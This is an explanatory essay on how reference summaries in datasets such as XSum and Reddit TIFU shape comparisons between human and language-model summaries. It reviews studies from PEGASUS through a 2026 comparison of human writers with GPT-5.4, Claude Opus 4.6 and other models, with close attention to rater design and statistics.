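The references in XSum are real summaries. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, collected 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. Each begins with a one-sentence summary, usually by the journalist who wrote the article. XSum uses this sentence as the reference and the rest of the article as the document. The references average 23 words and the documents 431.

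The journalist wrote the reference sentence as part of the article and had no reason to repeat all its facts in the rest of the text. One reference reports that a light aircraft killed a man and a child in an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The remaining text starts with "Authorities said the incident took place on Sao Joao beach", without having mentioned an incident. Later sentences let a rater confirm the deaths and the landing, but in other articles a fact appears only in the reference. This may be why the article about Zoe Tynan's death, as raters saw it, didn't give her age.

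A football article shows how this affects both the reference and the model. Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization*, print an article that begins with "The former Tottenham player, 29", because it lacks the sentence that introduced him. In that sentence, the BBC apparently reported that Barcelona had signed the Brazil midfielder Paulinho from Guangzhou Evergrande for 40 million euros. PEGASUS wrote nearly the same sentence, but with "for an undisclosed fee". The remaining text neither gives the fee nor describes it as undisclosed. The model had probably learned that BBC sentences about transfers mention a fee.

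(Lai and colleagues label the sentence with the 40 million euros as a freelancer's edit of the reference. The labels seem to be swapped, because the text they label as the reference doesn't mention a fee, and an editor couldn't have found one in the article.)

A model might also produce a missing fact because the complete article was in its training data. When Zhang and colleagues compared the PEGASUS training material with the test references, they found substantial overlap only for XSum. For 15 to 20 percent of its test articles, a single web page in the training collection contained at least 80 percent of the reference's word pairs. Some of these pages may have been the BBC articles with their first sentences intact. The researchers found no clear sign of memorization, since the model's summaries differed greatly from the references even where the overlap was complete. But if a model did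 reproduce a missing fact from its training data, raters would have no way to confirm it, even though it was true.

### How raters score the news references

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues had 30 Mechanical Turk workers rate summaries of 100 articles from each news dataset. Each summary went to three workers, who judged whether it was faithful to the article and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. Instruct Davinci, an OpenAI language model trained to follow instructions, wrote one set of summaries from instructions alone and another after seeing five articles with their reference summaries.

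| Summaries | CNN/DailyMail: faithful | Coherence | Relevance | XSum: faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| PEGASUS | 97% | 3.93 | 4.38 | 57% | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| Instruct Davinci, no examples | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 | 97% | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Instruct Davinci, five examples | 98% | 4.13 | 4.49 | 77% | 4.83 | 4.33 |

The CNN/DailyMail references are mostly faithful but score poorly for coherence, as one would expect of merged bullet points. The XSum references are quite coherent, but raters considered only 37 percent of them faithful.

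That figure is largely a result of removing each article's first sentence, which XSum uses as the reference summary. The raters apparently saw the shortened articles, since the researchers mention restoring the first sentences only for a later part of the study. Every reference would have been faithful to the complete article almost by definition, because it was a sentence of that article, so the journalists may have made no mistakes.

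On XSum, PEGASUS scored 20 percentage points higher than the references for faithfulness, but raters still found more than two-fifths of its summaries unfaithful. A researcher who compared the model only with the references could report that it was more accurate than professional journalists. Instruct Davinci scored 97 percent, which shows how low a standard the references set.

Models can also copy the flaws in poor references. When Instruct Davinci was given only five XSum references, its faithfulness score fell from 97 to 77 percent, while its coherence improved. It seems to have copied both the polished BBC style and the habit of stating facts that aren't in the article.

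Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use these references to train or evaluate systems for general news summarization. They add that the bullet points may be good on a news website. The low scores therefore don't measure how well journalists summarize.

### Summaries by the person it happened to

The Reddit TIFU dataset comes from a forum called "Today I F'd Up", where people confess to embarrassing mistakes. Kim, Kim and Kim (2018) collected its posts from January 2013 to March 2018 for *Abstractive Summarization of Reddit Posts with Multi-level Memory Networks*. The forum's rules require every post to end with a "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), a summary that describes the mistake and its consequences. The dataset has about 43,000 of these summaries, which average 23 words, while the posts average 433. PEGASUS was trained on these summaries.

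Reddit posters had clearer instructions than the writers of CNN highlights, and they knew the story better than anyone. They were also free to exaggerate and joke. In one post, a student comes home from a sporting event and realizes that a chemistry textbook and a binder of notes are still in Windsor, five hours away. The TL;DR ends with "I am now screwed for the rest of the semester", but the excerpt that Kim and colleagues print mentions only two tests the following week. Most Reddit readers would take the line as normal complaining, but a rater looking for unsupported claims could mark it down.

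Some summaries are funny only to someone who has read the post. In an example from Lai and colleagues, the poster is at an interactive pirate show, where actors mingle with the crowd. The poster mistakes a long-haired, tattooed man for an actor and asks for a photo, and the man starts swearing in Spanish. The TL;DR ends with "it was an evil hipster". A freelancer who edited it wrote that the man wasn't an actor, which is clearer but loses the joke. (The labels seem to be swapped here too.)

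The PEGASUS summary loses the joke, and because it calls the man a pirate, it also misses the misunderstanding that the whole story depends on. The freelancer who edited the summary didn't correct the error. A rater who had skimmed the post might not have noticed it either, because the summary is fluent and uses many of the post author's words.

*Multi-domain Summarization from Leaderboards to Practice* (Demeter, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives another example, in which the post's author wrote the summary "my mom's face dislikes popsicles being thrown at it". BART wrote that the author tossed the popsicle, hit the mother in the face and gave her a black eye. The judges thought BART's summary had better content, and it does contain more information. But the human summary has a comic voice, and the judges had no separate scale for that.

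Three of the researchers judged summaries of ten documents from each of six datasets. At least two of them scored the model's summary higher for information than the human one on eight of the ten CNN/DailyMail articles and four of the ten TIFU posts. This fits the idea that the CNN/DailyMail highlights are easier to beat than Reddit summaries, but with so few documents, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in six. The judges also knew which summary was human. They didn't read the documents, so they couldn't reliably tell useful information from invented details. One of the model summaries that scored higher than the human one repeats a long sentence word for word.

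### Models trained to beat the Reddit references

Stiennon and colleagues mainly worked with a larger collection of TL;DR summaries from about 3 million posts across Reddit. They filtered it down to 123,169 posts, most of them about relationships. About 7 percent came from the TIFU forum. They kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or word fragments), partly because very short summaries were usually poor. The references in this study were therefore better than the average TL;DR on Reddit.

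They trained their models in stages:

1. A language model learned to imitate the references.
2. Raters read pairs of summaries of the same post and chose the better one.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the raters' choices.
4. The first model practised writing summaries that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier style.

The smaller model trained with feedback had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Raters preferred its summaries to the references 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the references. The figure for the larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, was about 70 percent.

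The feedback-trained models had learned to write longer summaries, so the researchers adjusted for length here too. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted the winner of each comparison from which model or person had written each summary and the difference in length. Setting the lengths equal lowered the larger model's share of wins only from about 70 to 65 percent. Raters also gave its summaries a perfect 7 for overall quality 45 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the references.

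The 65 percent win rate is much better evidence of an advantage over the references than the PEGASUS ties, because it is a clear lead and the raters were well trained. The researchers hired them through Upwork and two other companies, paid them by the hour and discussed difficult cases with them. They agreed with the researchers on 73 percent of the comparisons, about as often as they agreed with each other.

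But the comparison favoured the model, because it had been trained on tens of thousands of these raters' choices and the Reddit posters weren't writing for them. The raters' instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance, with matching the post's style last. Before comparing two summaries, raters also wrote down what each one seemed to mean without having seen the post. This is a good way to find ambiguities, but it penalizes a summary like the one about the evil hipster, which the poster placed at the end of the story.

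Reward models can also favor summaries that misstate the purpose of a Reddit post. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries for TIFU posts, in which people tell a story rather than ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the altered summaries higher about two-thirds of the time, probably because many of the other posts do ask for advice. The larger one did so only about a quarter of the time.

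A win over the reference summaries may not mean that a model's summaries are good, as an earlier project by some of the same researchers suggests. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used human choices to train models on the same two sources, Reddit TL;DR and CNN/DailyMail. According to Stiennon and colleagues, its raters liked summaries that copied heavily from the source, and the models learned to copy. The researchers considered the results fairly poor, even though the raters considered them good.

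#### From Reddit to news

Stiennon and colleagues also had their Reddit-trained models summarize CNN/DailyMail articles without training them on news. The larger feedback-trained model averaged 5.25 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the references and 5.40 for a model of the same size trained on those references. The feedback-trained model's summaries averaged 175 characters, little more than half the length of the references.

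The researchers suggest that it would have done better with longer summaries. In their data, its score rose by 0.87 points per 100 characters. Extending that trend to the references' length would give it a score of 6.46, higher than anything else they tested. But few of its summaries were close to that length, so we can't tell from the data whether the trend would continue. Adjusting for length works well when the two sets of summaries overlap in length, as they did on Reddit after the filtering, but here it would be mostly guesswork.

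### The same model against both kinds of reference

Lai and colleagues compared PEGASUS summaries with the reference summaries in XSum and Reddit TIFU, using 120 documents from each dataset. Five Mechanical Turk workers scored the summaries for each document from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Reddit: reference | Reddit: PEGASUS | XSum: reference | XSum: PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4.35 | 4.65 | 4.47 | 4.19 |
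| Coherence | 5.43 | 5.75 | 6.42 | 6.42 |
| Accuracy | 5.44 | 5.39 | 5.04 | 5.21 |
| Coverage of important points | 4.31 | 4.65 | 4.30 | 4.02 |

PEGASUS scored higher overall than the reference summaries on Reddit and lower on XSum, both with a p-value of 0.02. On Reddit, its summaries were about as accurate as the posters' own summaries but covered more and were easier to follow. On XSum, the references scored lowest for accuracy, as expected if raters were checking for facts that weren't in the article, but they still scored higher overall because they covered more.

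In the study by Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, PEGASUS summaries scored higher than the XSum references on every quality, including relevance. The difference may come from what raters were asked to score. A fact that is missing from the article can make a summary look more complete to a rater scoring coverage, but a rater scoring relevance could count it as a fault. The two groups of raters also saw different articles, with different summaries next to the references.

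The study was mainly about editing. Freelancers with writing experience improved either the reference or the PEGASUS summary, without knowing where it came from, and others wrote summaries from scratch. Editing raised the scores of the Reddit references from 4.35 to 5.28 and those of the XSum references from 4.47 to 5.39. On Reddit, editors took 3.3 minutes on average to fix the author's summary, while writing a new one took 2.7 minutes, and the new ones scored higher. Some editors called the Reddit summaries "really bad", and one found the casual style so confusing that they rewrote every summary in their own way.

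These editors had an advantage over the original authors because they worked from nearly the same criteria as the raters. Raters also saw each original on the same page as its improved version, which probably made the original look worse. But this affected PEGASUS and the references alike, so it doesn't explain why PEGASUS beat the references on one dataset and lost to them on the other.

### Do diverse writing styles explain the Reddit result?

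Zhang and colleagues claimed that PEGASUS matched people on Reddit, but only after training on all the references, "perhaps due to its diverse writing styles". Stiennon and colleagues describe the PEGASUS paper as reporting instead that the model's Reddit summaries were worse than the human ones. The second experiment supports their reading, since the fully trained model scored half a point below the human summaries.

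The suggestion is reasonable because BBC opening sentences follow one house style, which a model can learn from a few examples, while thousands of Reddit users each write in their own way. But in the study by Lai and colleagues, raters scored plain summaries by strangers well above the originals, when they should have scored them badly if they expected a summary to sound like its author.

Raters preferred the references to summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' largest imitation-trained model more often than not, even though it learned from more than 100,000 references and was over 20 times the size of PEGASUS. They preferred a much smaller model's summaries to the references after that model also learned which summaries raters preferred. Stiennon and colleagues point out that a model trained by imitation learns from bad examples as well as good ones. Differences in the quality of Reddit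 summaries may therefore matter more than differences in style, though their Reddit dataset covers many more forums than TIFU.

PEGASUS's low scores with few examples may also have a simpler cause than the references, because all of those scores came from the version first trained on news articles. In tests with a smaller model, the same researchers found that training on news first worked better for news datasets, while training on general web pages first worked better for Reddit. A model trained only on news and news-like sites has to adapt to Reddit posts as well as Reddit summaries, which could take more than a few hundred examples. With all the references, the news and web versions performed about equally well on Reddit, so any disadvantage from training on news had disappeared by then.

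The ratings are too erratic to settle the question. On Reddit, the model trained on 100 references scored lower than the one trained on ten, which differences in writing style don't explain. Training the web version of PEGASUS on the same small sets of references would show whether the news articles were the problem. To test the effect of style directly, researchers could group the posts by how unusual the writing is and check whether PEGASUS falls further behind on the unusual ones.

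## Language models rated against human writers since 2022

PEGASUS was trained to imitate each dataset's reference summaries, but OpenAI's GPT-3 can summarize without them when a user pastes in an article and asks for, say, a three-sentence summary. Researchers have compared models of this kind with human writers several times since 2022. Some found the models better, some found no difference, and the largest study, from June 2026, found the human writers better. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the human writers, documents and questions the researchers chose.

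### From GPT-3 to "almost dead"

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3's summaries of 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles with those of BRIO and T0, two models fine-tuned on summarization datasets. Raters overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3's summaries. They saw no human-written summaries, so the study can't support any claim about human writers. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* nevertheless lists it among studies in which people preferred model summaries to human references.

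After their raters gave the news datasets' reference summaries low scores, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues hired six freelancers through Upwork to write better ones. The freelancers had experience writing blog posts, product descriptions and similar material. Three of them summarized each of 100 articles, 50 from CNN/DailyMail and 50 from XSum. They earned 4 dollars per summary, which took an estimated 12 to 15 minutes. Each summary was to be about 50 words long and written as if for a newsletter that keeps its readers up to date. For XSum, the writers saw the complete article, including the first sentence, which the dataset removes.

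Mechanical Turk workers scored 100 of the new summaries in the same way as the earlier ones. The table shows averages across the two datasets.

| Summaries | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelancers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

Human-written summaries scored 0.8 points higher for coherence and relevance when different people wrote them. This difference is larger than any gap between human and model scores that later studies have debated.

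For the main comparison, the researchers had Instruct Davinci write new summaries of similar length. The model kept exceeding its word limit, so they asked for 25 words and got about 50. The raters were five new freelancers and one of the writers. Each rater saw the same 100 unlabelled pairs and decided which summary was better overall and which contained more facts, with the option of a tie.

Overall preferences split evenly, and raters found the freelancers' summaries more informative 51.1 percent of the time. If the six raters' 600 judgements were independent, the 95 percent interval for that share would be about 47 to 55 percent. The real interval is wider because the raters judged the same 100 pairs and tended to agree. The freelancers could therefore have had a modest lead in content, but not a large one.

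Raters agreed moderately about which summary had more facts (alpha of 0.32) but hardly at all about which was better (0.07). Careless reading may not be the reason. *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023) reports an agreement of only 0.044 when its own authors carefully compared summaries by large and small models. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues report that each of their raters consistently preferred either the model's summaries or the freelancers'. If so, the even split depends on which raters they happened to hire. The rater who had also been a writer rarely copied from articles but chose the model's summaries, which copied a lot, 57 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of a preference, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in about one set of 100 pairs in five.

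In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five tasks: summarizing single news articles, sets of news articles, dialogues and computer code, and summarizing English articles in Chinese. For each task, they collected 50 documents newer than the models' training data, so the models couldn't have memorized the references. Two graduate students per task chose the better summary from each pair they were shown. In all five tasks, the students preferred the models' summaries to the human references.

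Other raters then found hallucinations in 43 sentences of GPT-4's summaries and 151 sentences of the human references. The researchers also give the share of hallucinations that add something the source doesn't mention rather than contradict it. Multiplying the totals by those shares gives the following counts.

| Task | Human: contradictions | Human: additions | GPT-4: contradictions | GPT-4: additions |
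|---|---|---|---|---|
| One news article | 5 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Several news articles | 17 | 45 | 3 | 2 |
| English to Chinese | 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Dialogue | 7 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Computer code | 5 | 41 | 6 | 3 |

GPT-4 did better than the human writers mostly because it added fewer details that weren't in the source. Outside the sets of news articles, the human writers contradicted the source 27 times and GPT-4 did so 23 times. Nobody checked whether the added details were true. Some may be, since a programmer who describes a piece of code may well know its purpose even if the code doesn't show it.

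The documents were new, but the reference summaries came from the usual sources. Those for single news articles came from the Daily Mail's website, as in CNN/DailyMail. For the Chinese task, a linguistics student corrected Google Translate's translations of the news references, so these "human" summaries were partly produced by machine translation.

Pu and colleagues conclude that most conventional research on summarization is no longer necessary. About 70 percent of the 100 recent papers they sampled proposed a new summarization method, a kind of work they consider obsolete. Other researchers evidently disagreed. Liu and colleagues counted 278 summarization papers at the field's major conferences and journals in 2025, up from 110 in 2020.

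### The case for human writers in 2026

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* is a direct reply to Pu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. They avoided the usual short news articles and sampled 1,820 documents from five other datasets:

- CNNSum has long excerpts from Chinese web novels, with plot summaries (300 documents).
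- SciNews pairs research papers with news articles that explain them to the public (300).
- DiverseSumm has sets of ten news articles about the same event (200).
- VISTA pairs recordings of conference talks with the abstracts of the papers they present (300).
- EurLexSum has European Union laws with official summaries in 24 languages (720).

For each document, three raters from Prolific saw the source and six unlabelled summaries in random order, without being told that one was human. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six without ties. The human summary ranked above each of the five models' summaries in 66 to 90 percent of pairings. It led on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 led on coherence.

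For the significance tests, reported in an appendix, the researchers pooled the five datasets and compared human and model scores document by document with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. They adjusted for multiple tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own threshold. With 20 tests, the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 20 for the smallest p-value, 2 × 0.05 ÷ 20 for the second smallest, and so on. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones. On average, no more than about 5 percent of the significant results should be false alarms. The Bonferroni correction is stricter because it limits the chance of even one false alarm.

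| Quality | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Faithfulness | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Coherence | p < 0.05 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.05 | not significant | p < 0.05 |
| Conciseness | not significant | not significant | p < 0.01 | not significant | not significant |

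This study is much more sensitive than the PEGASUS one. If its scores varied as much as the PEGASUS ratings did, it would usually detect a difference of about 0.09 points, so a statistically significant gap may still be too small to matter. The human leads on informativeness and faithfulness are two to six times that 0.09 points. The study found no significant difference in conciseness, and with its size it would probably have detected a gap of more than about 0.15 points.

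The true sensitivity is somewhat lower, because the test treats all 1,820 documents as independent. EurLexSum's test set has 188 laws in each language, and they appear to be the same laws, so many of the 720 EU documents must be translations of one another.

#### 120 new human summaries

The models may have seen some of the references during training, which could have helped them. To check this, Liu and colleagues had 81 people on Prolific write 120 new summaries, 24 for each dataset. The writers received the same detailed instructions as the models, had two hours for each summary and could consult books or Wikipedia but no AI tools. Other raters then scored the results under the main study's rules.

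On informativeness, the original references scored 0.34 to 0.45 points higher than the average of the five models on these documents, depending on the dataset. The new summaries scored 0.39 to 0.51 points higher than the models. On faithfulness, the lead was 0.29 to 0.38 points for the original references and 0.32 to 0.45 for the new summaries.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the main study understates the human advantage because the models had seen the references. The increases are only 0.03 to 0.09 points, and the paper gives no significance test for them. All ten went in the same direction, but informativeness and faithfulness were scored on the same summaries, so the ten results are closer to five independent ones, which would all go the same way by chance one time in 16. The new writers also knew what the summary was supposed to contain, an advantage the original writers lacked.

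The human lead didn't shrink, which is the more useful result. When Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues replaced the references for news articles, the human scores changed greatly. In this study they barely changed, so unusually good or bad references probably don't explain the lead.

### Why the verdicts conflict

Two smaller studies of specialised texts also disagree. In *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?*, Fonseca and Cohen (2024) showed raters the abstract of a scientific paper and three summaries of the paper, one by a human peer reviewer and two by language models. The models received 83 percent of the votes for best summary, but random votes would have given them 67 percent because they wrote two of the three summaries. The raters saw only the abstract, so they couldn't recognise a good point that a reviewer had found elsewhere in the paper.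 Fonseca and Cohen say they aren't claiming that the models' summaries are superior.

In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, experts compared four summaries and ranked the human one first in 52 percent of responses, while chance would give 25 percent. They also correctly identified the human summary 64 percent of the time, so some may have ranked it first because they knew a colleague had written it.

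| Study | Human summaries | Raters | Documents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues | Freelancers, about 50 words | Up to six freelancers | 100 news articles | Which is better? Which has more facts? | Even on both |
| Pu and colleagues | Existing references, some machine-translated | Two students per task | 50 for each of five tasks | Which is better? | Models ahead on every task |
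| Fonseca and Cohen | Peer reviewers | Evaluators who saw only the abstract | 30 scientific papers | Which of three is best? | Models got 83% of votes (67% by chance) |
| *Ten Headache Specialists* | Headache experts | Ten headache experts | Medical literature | Scores and ranking of four | Human first in 52% (25% by chance) |
| Liu and colleagues | Existing references, plus 120 new summaries | 167 people on Prolific | 1,820 from five datasets | Four scores and a ranking of six | Human ahead in 66% to 90% of pairings |

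#### One question or several

Liu and colleagues suspect that overall judgments mix fluency with content. This could be true of the students in the study by Pu and colleagues, who made only an overall choice between fluent model summaries and choppy references.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues found a tie between the model and the freelancers, and raters were still evenly split when asked separately which summary had more facts. Their Mechanical Turk workers, who scored each quality separately, rated the freelancers slightly higher for coherence and the model slightly higher for relevance and faithfulness, which is the opposite of the 2026 pattern. Separate scores let raters record a difference in content, but the summaries of these short news articles apparently differed little in content.

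#### Who wrote the human summaries

Pu and colleagues' result applies to references that people had written for other purposes, and such references can be very poor. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) reports an automatic fact-level comparison in which the human references did worse than even the weakest small model on all three measures. The references for meetings and media interviews missed much of the key information.

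That paper appeared in the same month as *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, and their abstracts seem to contradict each other because the two studies used different kinds of reference summary. A few lines written to label a conversation are much easier to beat than an official summary of an EU law, so neither result transfers to the other kind of text.

Studies that commission new summaries avoid this problem because the writers know the task. The table includes only two such studies, and their results still differ. In one, freelancers tied with a 2022 model, while in the other, people on Prolific beat five much stronger models from 2026.

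#### Short news and long documents

People did better in the 2026 study than in the earlier one, most likely because the material was different. If only the models had changed, people should have done worse. A 50-word summary of a news article has room for the main event and a few details, which the article usually puts near the top, so a competent writer and a competent model will choose much the same facts. A research paper or a law offers far more to choose from and more ways to choose badly.

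Liu and colleagues found some evidence that the human lead grows with the length of the paper being summarized. They divided the SciNews papers into three groups by length and compared the human summaries with the models' average, using scores from language models instead of people. The human lead on informativeness was 0.18 points for the shortest papers, 0.29 for the middle group and 0.54 for the longest. On coherence, the models led by 0.03 points on the shortest papers and trailed by 0.13 on the longest.

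Length may not be the only cause, because long papers can also be more technical. But news as a subject doesn't seem to help the models. On the sets of ten news articles in DiverseSumm, the newly written human summaries led by 0.44 points on informativeness, about as much as on the other datasets.

#### Accurate according to what?

Pu and colleagues counted any statement missing from the source as a hallucination, even if it was true. If a paper described an experiment on *Drosophila* and a journalist's summary added that this is a fruit fly, the addition would count as an error. It would not count as one if raters also checked statements against outside knowledge.

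To test how much this matters, Liu and colleagues used four automatic methods that split a summary into single claims and look for evidence for each. In the main version of the test, the evidence could come from the source or the web, and the human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models' on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the scores from the other version, in which only evidence from the source counted.

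| Dataset | Human summaries | Average of five models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | 0.843 | 0.780 | +0.063 |
| SciNews | 0.689 | 0.741 | −0.052 |
| DiverseSumm | 0.816 | 0.751 | +0.065 |
| VISTA | 0.798 | 0.734 | +0.064 |
| EurLexSum | 0.850 | 0.787 | +0.063 |

The choice of method reverses the result for SciNews, where journalists add background for general readers, but doesn't change who leads on the other four. The paper's introduction suggests that checking summaries only against the source systematically disadvantages human references, though its figures support this for only one kind of text. The hallucination counts by Pu and colleagues suggest that it also holds for computer code.

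The choice between checking a summary against the web and checking it against its source depends on whether readers want to learn about the subject or about the document. Even a true added fact would mislead someone who wants to know what a contract or a clinical record contains. Raters in the 2026 study could accept widely known facts from outside the source as faithful, while those in the earlier news study judged faithfulness to the article, so the two sets of faithfulness scores don't measure quite the same thing.

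### Testing the 2026 result

Only 167 of the 787 people who took the entry test for the 2026 study passed it. One expert in each field, such as Chinese literature or EU law, had scored the summaries of 20 documents. Candidates scored the same summaries, and their scores had to correlate with the expert's at 0.65 or higher on all four qualities. This test is a good way to exclude people who click at random, but it also excludes careful readers whose tastes differ from the expert's. If the law expert preferred the official summaries, candidates who preferred the models' would have tended to fail. The researchers don't report which summaries the experts or the rejected candidates preferred.

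They also sent raters reminders whenever alpha fell below 0.70 and dropped raters whose scores differed too much from the others'. The final alphas of 0.70 to 0.84 therefore partly reflect these rules.

The number of raters is less reassuring because they had to agree with five experts to be selected. If raters' tastes varied as much as in the earlier power simulations (a standard deviation of 0.44 points on a five-point scale), the tastes of 167 independent raters would add a standard error of only about 0.03 points. If the raters instead share the five experts' tastes, the standard error is closer to 0.2 points, which is larger than the smallest human lead of 0.17 but well below the largest of 0.51.

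The language models' own ratings offer some reassurance. Liu and colleagues had all five models score and rank the summaries, and excluded each model's ratings of its own work. The models had not been selected for agreement with an expert, but they still ranked the human summary higher in 70 to 95 percent of pairings. They used the same written definitions of quality as the human raters, so a bias in the definitions would affect both sets of ratings.

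#### Human summaries with a machine's help

Some "human" reference summaries are edited model output. For the references to the Chinese novels in *CNNSum* (Wei, Yan and colleagues, 2024), commercial language models first wrote a synopsis of each chapter. Human annotators then picked out the important events from the synopses and rewrote them as one summary, asking a model to find the original passage when two synopses conflicted. These references beat the models on this dataset. That result is good evidence for the value of a human editor, but it doesn't show that a person working alone does better than a model.

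According to Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, DiverseSumm's references are lists of questions and answers that GPT-3.5 produced and people checked, rather than prose summaries. Liu and colleagues don't explain where the human summaries in their comparison came from. Together, these two datasets supply 500 of the 1,820 documents.

The 120 newly written summaries should solve both problems, but those for the novels raise another. The excerpts in CNNSum average about 52,000 tokens, and a token of Chinese text is usually at least one character. To finish an average excerpt in two hours, a writer would have to read more than 430 characters a minute, with no time left for writing. The longest excerpts, at about 129,000 tokens, would require more than 1,000 characters a minute. Unless the researchers picked short excerpts, the writers must have skimmed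 or broken the rule against AI tools, and the paper doesn't describe any check that they followed that rule.

Raters had the same amount to read before they could judge a single set of summaries, and the paper doesn't report how long they took. Yet they agreed more on informativeness for the novels than for any other dataset. They may have judged informativeness by how many plot events a summary seemed to contain, which doesn't require reading the novel.

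None of this affects the datasets of scientific papers, talks and laws, where human writers lead by about as much. Those three datasets alone would make a stronger case for human writers.

#### Could the models have done better?

Each model wrote one summary per document from a fixed prompt. Liu and colleagues tried several alternatives on 120 documents and had raters judge the results. The table shows how often the human summary beat the models on each quality, with ties split evenly.

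| Instructions to the model | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 75% | 74% | 50% | 53% |
| Detailed, as in the main study | 71% | 68% | 42% | 49% |
| Detailed, listing the key claims first | 66% | 65% | 42% | 54% |
| Detailed, then correcting a draft | 69% | 64% | 44% | 56% |

Better instructions seem to help the models, although with 120 documents the smaller differences may be chance. Replacing a one-sentence instruction with a list of key claims lowered the human share on informativeness by nine percentage points. The researchers emphasize that humans stayed ahead with every version. But they tested only two techniques, and neither let a model search for sources or revise more than once, as a person with two hours could. An editor who used a model heavily would probably get better summaries from it.

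They also capped every summary at 1,024 tokens. The cap may have cut some short, since raters were told how to score a summary that breaks off. The human summaries were shorter on average than the models' in all five datasets, so the cap can hardly account for the humans' whole lead, and raters weren't just rewarding length, as they may have done on CNN/DailyMail.

#### Eight errors, or seven

The paper ends with a small demonstration in which Liu and colleagues asked the five models to write its abstract and compared the results with their own. They list eight errors, with at least one from each model. Claude's abstract, for example, gave the number of linguistic measures as eight instead of seven.

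One of the eight isn't clearly an error. Gemini wrote that models judging their own work inflate their scores mainly for informativeness and faithfulness. The researchers call this the reverse of their finding, because the human lead disappeared only for coherence and conciseness. But in their own figures, including self-judgments reduced the human lead most on faithfulness, by an average of 0.14 points, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for the other three qualities. Gemini's sentence fits these figures at least as well as the researchers' version.

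They didn't check the human abstract the same way. It states that human summaries are more reliable "particularly for claims involving reasoning or synthesis", but none of the paper's results separate claims by type, so a strict rater would have marked the sentence as unsupported. The demonstration doesn't affect the main result, because it has only one document and the judges knew who had written each summary. It does show that judges can easily miss unsupported claims in summaries they wrote themselves.

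#### Newer models

The five models were current when the researchers used them, between March and May 2026, but stronger ones have come out since. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published human ratings comparing the newer models' summaries with those of human writers. The leads on informativeness and faithfulness were at most about half a point, and changing the prompt narrowed them, so they could be smaller by now. This comparison is much easier to repeat than the PEGASUS one because Prolific is still operating and the paper includes its full prompts and rating instructions.
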